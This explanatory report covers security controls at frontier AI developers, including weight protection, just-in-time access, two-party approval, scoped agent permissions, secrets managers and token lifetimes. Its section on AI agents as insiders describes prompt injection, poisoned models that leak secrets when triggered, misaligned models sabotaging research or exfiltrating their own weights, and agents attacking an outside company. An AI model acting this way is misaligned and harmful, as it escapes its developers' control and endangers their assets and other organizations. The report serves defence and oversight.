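# Access control for frontier AI infrastructure: privileged accounts, secrets, tenant isolation and signed models

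## What has to be protected, and from whom

Access control limits who may reach a system and what they may do once inside. At a frontier AI developer (a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability), the most valuable things it protects are the files that hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through the developer.

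Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, puts training costs at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of running a model at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs chips and a description of the model's architecture, though it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

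The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Frontier models take up terabytes, and transferring a single terabyte takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or about three months on a one-megabit-per-second one. The ideas behind a model lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that exist in code, documents and researchers' heads at once, and that can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND chose to study weights partly because a developer can gather them in a few places and guard those.

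### A model's path through the data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone contains accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. The data storage zone holds datasets and saved models. Users, administrators and outside requests come in through the access zone. The management zone runs the services that schedule jobs, configure machines, manage identities and keep logs. The paper is a draft (SP 800-239) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Public comment closed on September 25, 2026, so the details may still change.

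A model starts in the computing zone. During training, its weights are spread across the memory of many accelerators, and the training program updates them at every step. At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which it can resume. Each checkpoint is another copy that has to be protected.

Checkpoints go to the data storage zone, often into object storage, where the basic operations are PUT, which writes an object, and GET, which retrieves one. Anyone with permission to GET a checkpoint can copy the model, and anyone with permission to PUT one may be able to replace it. Nearby data transfer nodes are built to move very large files in and out quickly, which would also help a thief take a checkpoint out.

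A deployment program puts the model into service by loading a checkpoint onto inference servers, the machines that answer requests. Customers reach these servers through an AI gateway, which checks credentials, routes requests, counts tokens and enforces rate limits. Customers and AI agents can both run the model without receiving its files. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as editing code or launching jobs. Some agents belong to customers and others to the developer's research staff.

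The table below traces one model along this path. A "principal" is any person, program or AI agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Developers restrict access differently, some much more tightly than shown here.

| Where the model is | Can read the weights | Can change them | Can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster (computing zone) | The training program; administrators of the machines | The training program; people and agents able to edit its code, data or settings | Researchers and agents with permission to submit jobs |
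| Checkpoint store (data storage zone) | Principals with read permission; storage administrators; transfer and backup programs | Principals with write permission | Nobody, until a program loads the checkpoint onto suitable hardware |
| Inference server (computing zone, behind the gateway) | The serving program; administrators of the machines | People and programs that choose which checkpoint to load | Customers, employees and agents with valid credentials |

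The management zone has no row of its own because it affects every row. An administrator of the identity service who has no permission to read a checkpoint may still be able to grant himself that permission. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small processor below the operating system that lets administrators restart the machine, change its boot settings and install firmware remotely. Guo and Tomlinson connect these controllers to the management zone over a separate network, and an intruder who takes one over can bypass most of the software protections above it. RAND's interviewees also worried about staff in operations or legal departments who hold emergency "break glass" access, sometimes to every relevant encryption key. Where a developer rents its machines, the operator's administrators may be a concern too.

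### How a system tells one principal from another

Every cell in that table depends on a few mechanisms. Authentication checks that a principal is who or what it claims to be, as when a researcher logs in with a password and a hardware key. Authorization determines what that principal may then do. For example, the storage service may let the researcher list the checkpoints but not download them. Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, so that a program that counts failed chips cannot read their memory.

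Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the key can read, so a thief who steals an encrypted disk can't use the data without the key. A hash is a short value computed from a file. Any change to the file will, for practical purposes, change the hash, so two engineers can confirm that they have the same terabyte of data by comparing hashes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. For example, an inference server can refuse to load a checkpoint that lacks a valid signature from the release team.

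Authentication, encryption and signatures each have a gap that attackers know well. Authentication checks the credential rather than the person using it, so a stolen credential still works. Encryption protects a checkpoint on disk, but ordinary accelerators can compute only with decrypted weights. A signature can be forged if its hash function is weak. RAND recounts how investigators discovered in 2012 that a long-running espionage operation had forged a Microsoft-signed certificate by exploiting weaknesses in MD5, an old hash function.

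### Theft, unauthorized use and tampering

Theft is serious mainly because nobody can undo it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove the safety training the developer put in before release. The controls against theft limit who can read the weights, encrypt them at rest and in transit, and restrict where data leaving an environment can go and how fast it can leave (egress control). Confidential computing uses hardware that encrypts memory in use and proves which code is running. It is meant to protect the weights while they are being used, when ordinary encryption has to stop.

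Unauthorized use means running the model for a purpose its developer has not approved, without stealing the weights. The user may be an outsider with an employee's token or a customer who has bypassed their usage limits. The developer can regain control by revoking the credential, if someone notices the misuse. The relevant controls are strong authentication at the gateway, short-lived credentials, per-user limits, and logs of requests and responses.

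Querying a model enough times can amount to theft. In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper imitation on them. RAND describes how one harm could lead to another: an attacker with an employee's credentials could reset the counter that limits a customer's queries, then distill the model through what looks like an ordinary account.

Tampering covers changes to weights, training data or code. It may involve no copying, so egress limits don't protect against it. The main defenses are write permissions, signatures, version history and a second person's approval. Guo and Tomlinson want a human to confirm that permissions, version control and approvals are in order before a model goes into production, as much to prevent the accidental release of the wrong model as to prevent sabotage. Thiergart is more concerned about sabotage. A covert change that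 slightly degrades a training run might go unnoticed for a long time while using up computing power. A developer with a trustworthy earlier checkpoint can reverse the damage once it finds it, but can't recover the lost time.

These harms correspond roughly to the older categories of confidentiality and integrity, and unauthorized use falls under both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, adds availability, which an attacker can damage by flooding a service with requests that take a lot of computation. It also extends the list of assets beyond weights to research software, inputs that could poison a model, and outputs that someone could use to copy it. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, so a system that met its highest security level could still, in principle, serve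 a sabotaged model.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attackers by what an operation can spend and what it starts with. It calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level (SL) as the protection needed against the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce these definitions and apply them to research ideas as well as model weights.

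| Attacker class | People, time and budget for one operation | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 likely thwarts most such efforts |
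| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders start with significant access | SL3 likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 likely thwarts most of them |
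| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

The wording is deliberately weaker at the top of the scale. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The controls required at each level are based on 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories from software flaws to armed break-in. Experts scored how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A defense against a method is normally first required at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the first three classes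 but feasible for at least one of the top two.

Credential theft covers four methods: social engineering (tricking someone into handing over access), guessing or cracking passwords, picking up credentials left exposed, and using one foothold to obtain wider access. These methods require few resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated exposed credentials and social engineering as feasible even for OC1, since success depends mostly on the defender's mistakes. Attackers can also combine the methods easily. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attacker exploited media software on an employee's home computer, for which a patch had existed for more than two years. The attacker then installed a program that recorded keystrokes and used the captured password to reach the company's sensitive material.

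Insiders are harder to classify. RAND's human intelligence category includes five methods that work through people: bribery or persuasion, extortion, planting a candidate, leverage over the organization, and access that its leaders approve. But RAND notes that insider threats also fall under many of the other categories. A recruiter can also hide whom he works for, for example by posing to a worried researcher as a fellow campaigner for slower AI development. Many insiders mean no harm and simply make mistakes.

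RAND's scale first includes insiders at OC3, where it groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND concedes that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. So a developer that reports meeting SL2 has told the public very little about whether a discontented engineer could steal a model.

### AI agents as insiders

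In RAND's 2024 definitions, insiders are people. Guo and Tomlinson now describe autonomous agents as insiders too, and Thiergart and colleagues list AI models that are compromised or misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "a distinct form of insider threat". The reasoning is that a storage service cannot distinguish a valid token sent by an engineer from one sent by an agent working in her name, and the agent can do whatever the token permits, quickly and in many copies at once.

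An agent can become an attacker without intending to. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will process, and the agent carries them out with its own permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a slower version, in which an adversary poisons training data so that the finished model gathers or sends out secrets when triggered. They also mention a more ordinary case, in which a coding assistant with broad access shows a user material he has no permission to see. Thiergart and colleagues also consider a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies its own weights out. That possibility looked more speculative before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company.

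Whoever assigns permissions should respond to these cases in much the same way, by granting fewer permissions, making them expire sooner and closing the route out. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect defenses against states to cover much of the risk from models, and their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. I think that leaves a gap, because several of the usual protections against insiders do not work on AI agents. An agent has no referees to interview and cannot be deterred by prosecution, so the technical limits matter more.

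### What kinds of evidence there are

Design documents and standards explain what an access control guarantees if people configure it correctly and keep its keys safe. Many breaches begin when one of those conditions fails, so a sound design is weak evidence that a particular cluster is secure. Security researchers test and scan real systems, but only those they can reach and may lawfully probe. Their findings show that a flaw existed, but not how common it is inside frontier developers' private networks.

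Incident reports show what attackers actually did, but only when someone detected the attack and chose or was required to disclose it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting public incidents would therefore make the most capable attackers look rarer than they are. Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, but they decide what to publish about them.

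Some of the evidence is expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, and its feasibility scores represent what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. The specialists disagreed much more about state attackers than about amateurs. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 security and moving towards SL3, with some well below that. She presented this as her own impression and said that the information was not publicly stated anywhere.

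## How privileged access is limited and approved

Privileged access is permission to administer systems or to read or change sensitive assets such as model weights. An account with standing access holds that permission all the time, even for months after its owner has moved to another project. Just-in-time access gives permission for a stated task and expires automatically after a short period. Privileged access management is the work of granting, monitoring and withdrawing these permissions. Its strictest form is zero standing privilege, which *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes as issuing administrative credentials only while an active task requires them.

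### One request to read a checkpoint

Suppose a training run has produced a model that gives garbled answers, and an engineer needs to inspect one checkpoint to find out why. She has no standing access to the checkpoint store, so she has to request access.

An administrator logs in with a password and a hardware key, a small device that answers a new cryptographic challenge each time. The answer works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect one that an attacker could use. This stops attackers who have guessed, bought or phished her password, but malware on her laptop can still use her open session after she logs in. RAND's security level 2 (SL2) narrows that gap by requiring the key again for every sensitive action, or for any action more than, say, 60 seconds after she last used it.

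Next, the access service checks her laptop. Under RAND's SL3, a device can join the network only if it has the required monitoring software and encryption, and staff should install critical security updates within two days. This check stops a thief who has her password and hardware key but works from his own computer. A laptop with an undiscovered flaw will still pass, as will a dishonest engineer's well-maintained laptop.

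The person requesting access then states a reason. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis* (2024), which deals with remote work, lists what a just-in-time request should contain: the resource, the type of work and the period. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) applies the idea to the automated systems that build and release software, and turns the reason into a signed record that a program can check. Its sample record names a release manager as the approver, gives an emergency patch as the reason and expires just under six hours after issue. A program can reject a request that refers to a closed or invented incident. Having to give a reason discourages idle browsing and forces someone using a stolen account to record an explanation, although a plausible lie can still pass the check.

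Two-party authorization requires a second authorized person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this rule for employees who need model weights, and OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes multi-party approval for storage that contains them. The rule stops an attacker who controls only one account or an engineer acting alone, but it fails if the approver is careless, deceived or involved in the theft.

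Once the colleague approves, a credential broker (a service that hands out temporary credentials) opens a session. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes a design for software builds in which these credentials last for minutes and work only for the approved job, so a leaked token is of little use. But a short session doesn't stop its user from copying the checkpoint, since connections inside a data center can move very large files quickly.

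The session therefore has to limit what she can do as well as how long she can do it. Google's guidance on least privilege recommends small, single-purpose functions over open-ended interactive interfaces. The engineer might get a function that reports statistics for each layer of the model, but no command line on the storage server. At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights, even for authorized users. They have to work through a vetted interface, in an environment that tightly limits output, or on an isolated network. The interface needs careful design, because an engineer could extract the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

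While she works, the system records her actions. RAND recommends that, from SL2 upwards, these records be kept in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. At SL3, people also review a sample of the activity, and employees know this, which may deter some of them. The records help investigators afterwards, but they help prevent a theft only if someone reads the alert before the copy is complete.

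When a user's period of privileged access ends, the system withdraws the permission automatically. People who change teams don't keep access that someone forgot to remove, and a thief who later steals the user's credentials can't use the expired permission. Expiry can't recover data that has already left the system. New accounts or long-lived keys that the user created during the session can also still work, unless the system blocks or tracks those too.

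### Rules about who may ask

The engineer could make her request only because a rule allowed it. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as "training engineer", and people get the permissions of the roles they hold. RAND's SL1 requires only a few predefined roles, such as engineering and human resources. With roles that broad, an engineer who works on billing could have the same permissions as one who works on training.

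Attribute-based access control grants or denies each request based on facts about the person, the resource, the device and the current circumstances. A rule might let an engineer read a checkpoint if she belongs to the project that produced it, her laptop has passed its check and the incident is still open. These rules fit the task better than roles do, but they are harder to audit. An auditor can print a list of a role's members, but has to work through many combinations of attributes to find everyone who could satisfy a rule. Anyone who can edit the project's membership list can, in effect, grant access to its checkpoints.

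Both kinds of rule need maintenance. CERT NZ's *Enforcing the principle of least privilege*, guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team, recommends comparing each person's roles with what the job requires and giving administrators a separate account for administrative work. If an administrator opens a malicious email attachment in her ordinary account, the attacker gets only that account's permissions.

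Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The person who requests access can't approve it, and neither the requester nor the approver should be able to change the rule or erase the record. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers divide the work this way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyzed what frontier developers have published about their safeguards. It found descriptions of the mechanisms that enforce access policy, but no named person or team that writes the policy. The paper notes that companies may have such owners without disclosing them.

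### The arithmetic of exposure and approval

At SL3, RAND would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network. If, for example, 50 engineers all have standing access, their accounts are open for 50 × 168 = 8,400 account-hours a week. If each instead uses two hours of just-in-time access a week, the total is 100 account-hours, or 1/84 as many.

The risk of theft doesn't fall by the same factor, because an attacker who controls an engineer's account can wait for her next session or file a request in her name. But he must now act within a short window or ask a person for permission, and the security team has 100 hours of activity to examine instead of 8,400.

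How much a second approver helps depends heavily on who is allowed to approve. Suppose each of the 50 accounts independently has a 2% chance of being compromised over some period. The chance that an attacker gets at least one is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6%. If any account can approve any other's requests, the attacker needs two. The chance of getting exactly one is 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 37.2%, which leaves about 26% for two or more.

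If only five of the 50 people can approve requests and only the other 45 can make them, the attacker needs at least one account from each group. The chance of getting one is 9.6% for the approvers and 59.7% for the requesters, and multiplying these gives about 6%. The table adds two less favorable variations. All the inputs are invented for illustration.

| Approval rule | What the attacker needs | Chance |
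|---|---|---|
| No second approval | Any one of 50 accounts | 64% |
| Any account can approve any other | Any two of 50 accounts | 26% |
| Separate pool of five approvers | One of 45 requesters and one of five approvers | 6% |
| Separate pool, but attackers concentrate on the approvers, whose accounts now each have a 10% chance of compromise | The same | 24% |
| Separate pool at 2%, but an honest approver accepts one false request in ten | One of 45 requesters, and either a compromised approver or a mistaken one | 11% |

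A small pool of approvers is an obvious target, and most of the benefit disappears if attackers concentrate on it. The developer can reduce this risk by giving approvers dedicated devices and stricter checks. If that cuts each approver's chance of compromise to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to about 1.5%. In the last row, the attacker doesn't need an approver's account because he can send a convincing request to an honest approver.

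### Why the two approvals are often not independent

The calculation assumes that accounts are compromised independently. But the engineer and her approver probably use the same model of laptop, the same management software and the same login service, and a flaw in any of these could expose both accounts. If the chance of such a shared failure is 1%, the overall chance can't fall below 1%, however many approvers the developer adds. RAND plans for an attacker who holds several employees' devices. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that the attacker can't propose and approve one overnight before anyone else sees it.

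The requester and approver can also collude to break the rule. This is easier when the requester chooses the approver, and harder when the system picks one at random from another team. Not all developers claim to protect against determined insiders. In its 2025 account, Anthropic classed anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process model weights as a potential "sophisticated" insider, which includes everyone who could file the request described above. It put such insiders outside the scope of the security standard it was adopting.

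Routine approval is a less dramatic problem but probably a more common one. An approver who has accepted 200 honest requests has little reason to look hard at the next. Carlucci and colleagues argue that when people review code written by AI agents and read the agent's explanation alongside it, even careful reviewers end up confirming the stated intention instead of judging the code themselves. A well-written reason for access could have the same effect on an approver. Carlucci and colleagues also expect controls to weaken together as exceptions accumulate and the number of reviews grows faster than the number of reviewers. Their analysis relies on public documents, so it identifies plausible failures but does not measure how often they occur.

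An administrator who can edit the approval rule alone could bypass it by adding himself to the pool of approvers, switching the rule off temporarily, or registering a new hardware key in an approver's name. RAND warns about similar bypasses in systems that require two people to approve code changes, such as a "force submit" button or a way to reach the files without the standard tools. The remedy is to require two-party authorization for changes to the rule, the list of approvers and the registered keys as well, because the system is only as secure as the account of anyone who can change one of these alone.

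### Emergency access

Many organizations keep "break-glass" accounts for when the approval system fails or an outage is too urgent to wait for approval. These accounts have wide permissions that a few people can use immediately. The argument for giving them standing access is that any delay prolongs the outage. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that they often contribute to the incidents they are meant to fix, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker used an account with this kind of elevated access.

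That paper's alternative is an emergency account with no permissions except to request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and using the account immediately alerts the security team. This avoids permanent privileged access, but it works only if the approvers are awake and the approval service is running, and the emergency may be a failure of that service. A developer could cover that case by splitting an offline credential between two people, so that neither can use it alone.

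At SL5, RAND bars alternative access and key recovery. A developer that follows this rule has no emergency route for a thief to use, but it can't recover an encrypted checkpoint if it loses the key.

### Delay, and how to reduce it

The main objection to these limits is that they slow research. Researchers open checkpoints to debug them, compare them and study how models work internally, often without knowing in advance what they will need. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, would fail its SL3 rules because they require full access to the weights. Its experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A slow approval process also encourages people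 to find ways around it, and each emergency exception makes the next one easier to request.

Public measurements of how much access approvals delay work are scarce. OpenAI wrote after the July 2026 incident that raising security standards in its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That statement covers much more than access approvals, so readers can't tell how much of the cost and delay came from them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems for agents. It proposes measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and added waiting time, as well as attacks prevented. Developers could collect the same figures for their human staff.

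If 50 engineers each make one access request per working day and wait 15 minutes for an answer, they spend a total of 62.5 hours a week waiting. If five approvers share the requests, each handles ten a day, which is enough for approval to become a habit. Granting four-fifths of the requests automatically would cut the waiting to 12.5 hours a week and leave each approver with two requests a day. This would help security as well as research, because approvers would have more time to question each request.

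*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper about AI agents, suggests sorting tasks by how critical they are and how easily someone can reverse them. Routine, reversible tasks can have standing permissions, while high-stakes tasks need permissions that adapt to the risk. A developer can use the same test to decide which access requests the system can safely grant automatically. Restarting a failed job or reading its error log would need no human approval, but reading a complete checkpoint would, because a theft of weights can't be reversed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that automatic grants reduce transparency and user control, so a developer that relies on them should still log every grant and have someone review a sample.

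Sorting requests by sensitivity answers much of the objection about delay, but it doesn't help interpretability researchers who need flexible access to the full weights every day. They need either an isolated environment, which RAND describes as more expensive and harder to scale, or a weaker access rule.

### Narrower permissions for AI agents

Suppose the engineer asks an AI agent to investigate the garbled answers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an agent can act with authority she delegates or under its own identity. Letting it use her login is the simplest arrangement but also the most dangerous, because a prompt injection could then exploit every permission she has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task and requiring explicit authorization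 for any increase, so that it doesn't inherit broad permissions assigned at deployment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets limits at five levels, which in this case might work as follows:

- **Tools:** the agent can see a log reader and a statistics function, but no download command.
- **Calls:** it can use the log reader only while the current step requires logs.
- **Arguments:** it can open the logs of this training run and no other.
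- **Data:** the log reader removes any passwords or keys before returning the text.
- **Delegation:** if the agent asks a second agent to draw a chart, that agent receives the numbers and no access to the logs.

Someone or something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system called CapScope sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task using only trusted input, stores each agent's permissions outside the text the model processes, and checks every tool call against them. A hidden instruction can still change what the agent attempts, but it can't change the stored permissions.

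Time limits protect less against agents than against people, because an agent can make thousands of calls in a session designed for a person. *Sovereign Execution Broker* therefore proposes tying each credential to a signed description of one action, which the agent can carry out only once. The extra checks add little work when a program performs them, but they work only if someone has described the permitted actions correctly.

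*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve access for others. A developer that automates approvals should therefore treat the approving agent as a privileged principal and hesitate to count it as the second party in a two-party approval. If the requesting and approving agents run on the same model, a hidden instruction that works on one may well work on the other. The paper treats any channel between agents as two-way, because even a returned result can carry instructions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) calls for developers to report whether their models can increase their own access without human involvement.

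Agents are easier to restrict than people in one respect. Companies gave employees broad roles because nobody could reset each person's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions before the agent starts. An agent can't misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable it is. But the program can misread an ambiguous task, and a manipulated prompt can request more access than the engineer intended. This protection also covers only the credentials that the system controls, so an agent can still use a forgotten key it finds in a configuration file.

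## How keys, tokens and other secrets are protected

A secret is a password, key, token or certificate key that gives its holder access, such as a key forgotten in a configuration file. Most secrets are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them.

The table ranks the main kinds of secret at an AI developer by what a thief could do with them, starting with the most dangerous. The order is approximate, because a badly configured token can give far more access than tokens of its type usually do.

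| Secret | Normal use | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Token-signing key | The login service signs tokens with it so that other systems accept them | He can issue tokens in anyone's name, including an administrator's |
| Administrator's cloud key | Creating machines, storage and accounts | He can copy checkpoints, change access rules and create more keys |
| Package-repository credential | Publishing software that other machines install | He can publish an altered package, which runs with the permissions of every job that installs it |
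| Service-account token | Identifying one program to other services | He can do whatever that program can do, which for a serving program includes reading the weights |
| Encryption key | Decrypting stored checkpoints | He can read the files it protects, if he also gets a copy of them |
| User API key | Sending requests to a model | He can run the model at the owner's expense |

Keys that sign model files also belong near the top, since a thief could use one to pass off an altered model as genuine.

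A leaked secret often exposes others. According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through an Azure access token that granted access to more than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained more keys and passwords.

### Secrets managers and hardware modules

Programmers often leak secrets by writing them into code. Toyota and Microsoft both suffered breaches after public code repositories exposed their credentials, and researchers who scan public code keep finding more of them.

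A secrets manager is a service that stores secrets in encrypted form and releases each one only to the people and programs allowed to use it. A program's code can then request a database password instead of containing it. The developer can change the password in one place, and the manager's log shows which programs fetched it and when. But once a program has fetched a secret, it holds an unencrypted copy, which it may accidentally write to an error report. The manager is also an attractive target because it holds so many secrets. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), a design article from an open-source project that gives identities to programs, still describes concentrating secrets as often worthwhile, because a developer can guard one store better than many configuration files.

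Some keys are too sensitive to give to any program, so they are kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device. A program sends the HSM data to encrypt, decrypt or sign, and gets back the result but never the key. Cloud companies offer access to HSMs through key management services. In *Data protection*, part of the documentation for its cloud, AWS, Amazon promises that keys never leave its modules unencrypted. However, a customer who creates a key elsewhere and imports it remains responsible for any copy outside the module, which a thief could steal without attacking the module.

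A hardware security module prevents an attacker from copying a key, but an attacker who takes over a program with permission to use the key can still send the module his own requests. He loses that ability when the developer cuts off the program's access, though he keeps anything the module has already decrypted or signed for him.

### How envelope encryption protects a checkpoint

A key management service can't process a whole checkpoint. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* gives a limit of 64 KiB per request for its service, so encrypting one terabyte directly would take more than 15 million requests. Envelope encryption gets around this by using two keys. A data key encrypts the checkpoint, and a master key encrypts the data key. Saving a checkpoint works as follows:

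1. The training program generates a new data key, which for 256-bit encryption is only 32 bytes long.
2. It encrypts the checkpoint with the data key on its own machine.
3. It sends the data key to the key management service, which encrypts ("wraps") it with the master key and returns the result.
4. The program stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the unwrapped one from memory.

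To load the checkpoint, a program sends the wrapped data key to the service, which unwraps it if the program has permission. The program then decrypts the checkpoint with the unwrapped key. The master key never leaves the service.

A storage administrator who copies both the encrypted checkpoint and its wrapped data key still can't read the model without permission to use the master key. Google Cloud recommends a new data key each time a program writes data, so someone who steals one data key can open only one checkpoint. The key management service can also log every request to unwrap a key, which gives investigators a record of who opened which checkpoint. If the developer disables the master key, nobody can open any more of the checkpoints whose data keys it protects.

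This protection depends on who may ask the service to unwrap a key. If 200 programs have that permission, an attacker needs to control only one of them. Starting at SL2, RAND requires 256-bit encryption and a key management system. At SL3, the keys must be on machines that don't run less-secure applications and aren't shared with other organizations.

### A program's first credential

A program has to prove its identity before it can use a secrets manager or key management service. If it does so with a password, that password needs protecting too. SPIFFE's *Solving the Bottom Turtle* describes this circular problem, in which protecting secrets requires access control, access control requires identity, and proving an identity requires a secret.

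Engineers call the credential that a machine uses to log in to a secrets manager "secret zero". Somebody usually puts it on the machine by hand or with a setup script and leaves it there for years because changing it might break something. Moving every other secret into a well-run manager does little good if anyone who can read one file on a training server can get secret zero and use it to fetch them all.

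Workload identity removes the need for a stored secret zero. The system works out what a program is from evidence about the machine and the running process, then issues it a short-lived credential. In SPIFFE's design, a training job gets its identity like this:

1. A helper program on the server proves which machine it is running on. The server contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a built-in key that nobody can copy out. The identity service encrypts a challenge that only this chip can decrypt, and checks the chip's public key against a list of approved machines.
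2. The training job connects to the helper, which asks the operating system about it: which user account it runs under, for example, and which container image it came from.
3. The identity service compares these facts with a registration record. The record might say that a job from a certain image, on certain machines, is "training/run-42".
4. The job receives a certificate in that name, which the system renews automatically before it expires.

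The job can show its certificate to the secrets manager. If a storage service accepts such certificates, the job can show it there directly and needs no password. *SPIFFE at the BotAuth BoF*, a set of slides by Kasselman promoting the approach, presents workload identity as a general replacement for API keys. A developer will still need a secrets manager for outside services that accept only a fixed key.

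The helper also has to verify that it is connected to the real identity service, or an impostor could supply false identities. Operators usually copy a file of trusted certificates to every machine beforehand, which brings back some of the manual setup that workload identity was meant to remove. SPIFFE proposes that the identity servers prove their identity with TPMs too. A developer that rents its machines could instead rely on the cloud provider to vouch for them, but would then have to trust the provider's control plane.

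Workload identity mostly moves the risk to the registration records and the machines themselves. According to SPIFFE, the registration records contain no secrets, so a developer can keep them in an ordinary version-control system. But anyone who can edit them can give a malicious program the identity of the serving program, so changes to them need a second person's approval, just as changes to access rules do. The chip proves which machine is asking, but not that the machine is free of malware. An attacker who controls the operating system can lie to the helper about which program is running, and so obtain any identity registered for that machine.

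### How much expiry helps

A credential stolen at a random moment while it is valid has, on average, half of its validity period left. A thief could therefore use a 365-day key for about 182 days on average and a one-hour token for 30 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of 8,760.

Short token lifetimes may protect better than the average suggests if a thief needs time to get a stolen token to where he can use it, or worse if he needs very little time to do serious damage. For example, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, a plausible speed inside a data center. The table shows both effects, assuming the theft happens at a random moment.

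| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance it still works 20 minutes after the theft | Chance of enough time to copy one terabyte, starting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 94% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 67% | 78% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 0% | 11% |

If a credential turns up in an old log file, a one-hour token is far safer than a key that lasts a year, but the short lifetime offers little protection against someone already inside the network who is ready to copy a checkpoint.

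The last three lifetimes come from AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, guidance on login systems for research collaborations. For tokens that a service can verify offline, it recommends a default lifetime of one hour, a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of six hours. Offline verification means the service checks the token's signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but in practice nobody can revoke such a token before it expires. AARC chose the six-hour maximum because incident responders typically take about that long to act.

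If a service checks with the issuer each time a token is used, the developer can revoke the token at once and so can let it last longer. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft written for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, similarly sets a baseline lifetime for tokens and adjusts it according to whether the system can revoke them and detect compromise.

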